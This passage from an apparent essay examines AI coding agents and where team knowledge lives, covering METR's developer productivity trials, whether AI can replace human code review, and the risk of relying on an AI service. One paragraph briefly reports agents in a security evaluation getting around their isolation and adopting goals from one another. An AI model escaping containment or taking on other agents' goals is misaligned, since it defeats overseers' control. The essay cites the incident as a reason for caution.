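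For some code, teams can write better specifications and keep them, as a defender of the analogy might suggest. If an agent writes a function that rounds currencies according to published rules, and the function passes thorough tests, there seems little reason for anyone to read it. But a specification complete enough to regenerate the whole payments service would have to include the bank's habits, which reports finance still uses and which failures the company can't accept. Only somebody who had what Naur called the theory of the program could write it. The analogy therefore works best for the parts of a system that need the least local knowledge.

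### METR's slowdown, and what came after it

AI's lack of this local knowledge seemed to be one reason it slowed experts down in 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which developers took 19% longer with AI but thought they had been faster. The developers knew their projects very well, with an average of five years and 1,500 commits on each. The researchers looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and judged five likely, including the AI's lack of knowledge about the code that nobody had written down.

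One developer complained that the model lacked the knowledge of "this weird case of backwards compatibility" that it needed to keep a particular line. Gwen could have said the same about her pause. But the evidence for this cause came from what developers told the researchers, and nobody measured how much of the 19% it explained. The tools also sometimes supplied knowledge that the experts lacked. One developer said the AI had found a helper function for tests that they "didn't even know existed".

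The slowdown in METR's first trial has probably ended. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for ten developers from the first trial and by 4% for 47 new ones. Both estimates are compatible with no change, but the true saving is probably larger, because 30 to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data and finds a saving of 6% overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

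By the autumn of 2026, METR was studying the acceleration of research at Anthropic. After 11 weeks, it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

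The 2025 trial therefore doesn't prove that agents can't work on a mature system without its experts. But none of the later figures measures how often agents miss an unwritten reason behind the code. A team can work twice as fast and still delete an essential line because nobody wrote down why it was there. Meta's agents were still making mistakes of this kind in its pipeline before the company gave them the files.

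### Who can check the agent's work?

Even if an agent does most of the work, somebody still has to judge whether the result is right. That takes understanding that people have usually built by doing the work themselves. As engineers delegate more, they may get worse at checking just as there is more to check.

The developers in METR's first trial supervised the AI unusually well. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, 75% of them read every line, and 56% often had to make major changes. They could do this because they had spent years writing the code. Nobody has followed a team long enough to see what happens when such developers leave, but there are reasons for concern. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers who had learned with AI fell furthest behind those who had learned without it on questions about finding faults. At Anthropic, only an experienced security engineer could see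 what was wrong with Claude's clever proposal.

Human review also slows teams down. Chen and Stratton found that coding agents made developers more productive, but that firms' output rose by less because changes piled up in code review. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* likewise reports that developers using AI write much more code, but that the amount of software they release grows by less. These delays give managers a reason to consider having another agent review the code.

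There is a good case that AI systems can hold the knowledge instead. An AI reviewer can read all of a long change at any hour and compare it with every file it touches, whereas a human reviewer such as Farid sometimes approves a change after reading half of it. Even before AI, human reviewers at Microsoft found mostly small logic errors, which an agent can also look for. Meta's agents found and corrected faults in each other's notes over three rounds. Kainan and Hershman propose a system that compares the log of an agent's session with the company's rules and calls in a person only when necessary.

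The evidence doesn't yet show that a team can do without human review. Meta's critic agents reviewed short notes, and other agents scored the improvement. Kainan and Hershman describe a design but report no results from using it. A useful trial would randomly assign changes to review by AI alone or by AI and a person, then compare how many failures from each group reached customers over the following year.

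Two agents can also lack the same information. If neither has any record of the double charges, the second will approve deleting the pause for the same reason that the first proposed it. More capable reviewers won't fix this unless somebody gives them the missing information. Agents may also influence each other. Kainan and Hershman describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, during a security evaluation, got around their isolation and adopted goals from one another. Reviewing code for an online shop is a very different task, but the incident is a reason not to assume that several agents provide several independent checks.

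Human reviewers often lack the missing knowledge too. Farid knew only that the pause was Gwen's, and four of her other colleagues knew even less. The team often needs a person to decide what the service must never do, and that may not require reading the code. Gwen could have an agent build a separate check that compares the bank's record of charges with the shop's orders every hour and raises an alarm if a customer has paid twice. The check would catch the fault no matter who wrote the code or how badly anyone reviewed it.

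This seems the best answer to the supervision problem, at least for failures that leave a clear trace in money or data. Gwen knows to ask for that check because she spent a weekend refunding customers. Someone who had only approved agents' changes might not think of it until after the first double charge, although an agent would probably suggest it if asked what could go wrong with payments.

### When the agent isn't there

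A team that keeps its knowledge in an AI service has a new kind of truck factor, since every engineer can lose access to that knowledge at once. The risk from ordinary outages may be fairly small. Suppose the service is down for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours, and the payments team has 20 serious incidents a year. If outages and incidents are unrelated, an incident will begin during an outage about once in ten years. They may well be related, though, because the shop and the AI service could depend on the same cloud provider. The team could also lose access for longer if the supplier raised its prices or the company's lawyers banned the tool.

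How much the team would lose depends on where it has kept its notes. Context files in the repository are plain text that engineers can read, and Meta says its files work with most leading models. Memory stored only in one supplier's product could disappear when the subscription ends. The reasons behind an agent's changes are even easier to lose. Kainan and Hershman point out that tools often keep transcripts of sessions but don't link them to the commits they produced, so an engineer who wants to know why the refund check moved may have to search thousands of transcripts.

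A team can have good notes and still be unable to use them. Storey has written about projects with low intent debt but high cognitive debt, where the intent is well recorded but the team still doesn't understand the system. During an outage, Oskar could open the refunds file, find the five most important source files listed, and then spend an hour working out what the first one did. Someone who had read them before would be much quicker.

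Developers are already reluctant to work without AI. One of METR's participants compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber, and another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Developers who are reluctant to work without AI may still be able to. The payments team could test whether it still can by turning the agent off for an afternoon and rehearsing a refund failure in the test environment, with Lena and Gwen unreachable.
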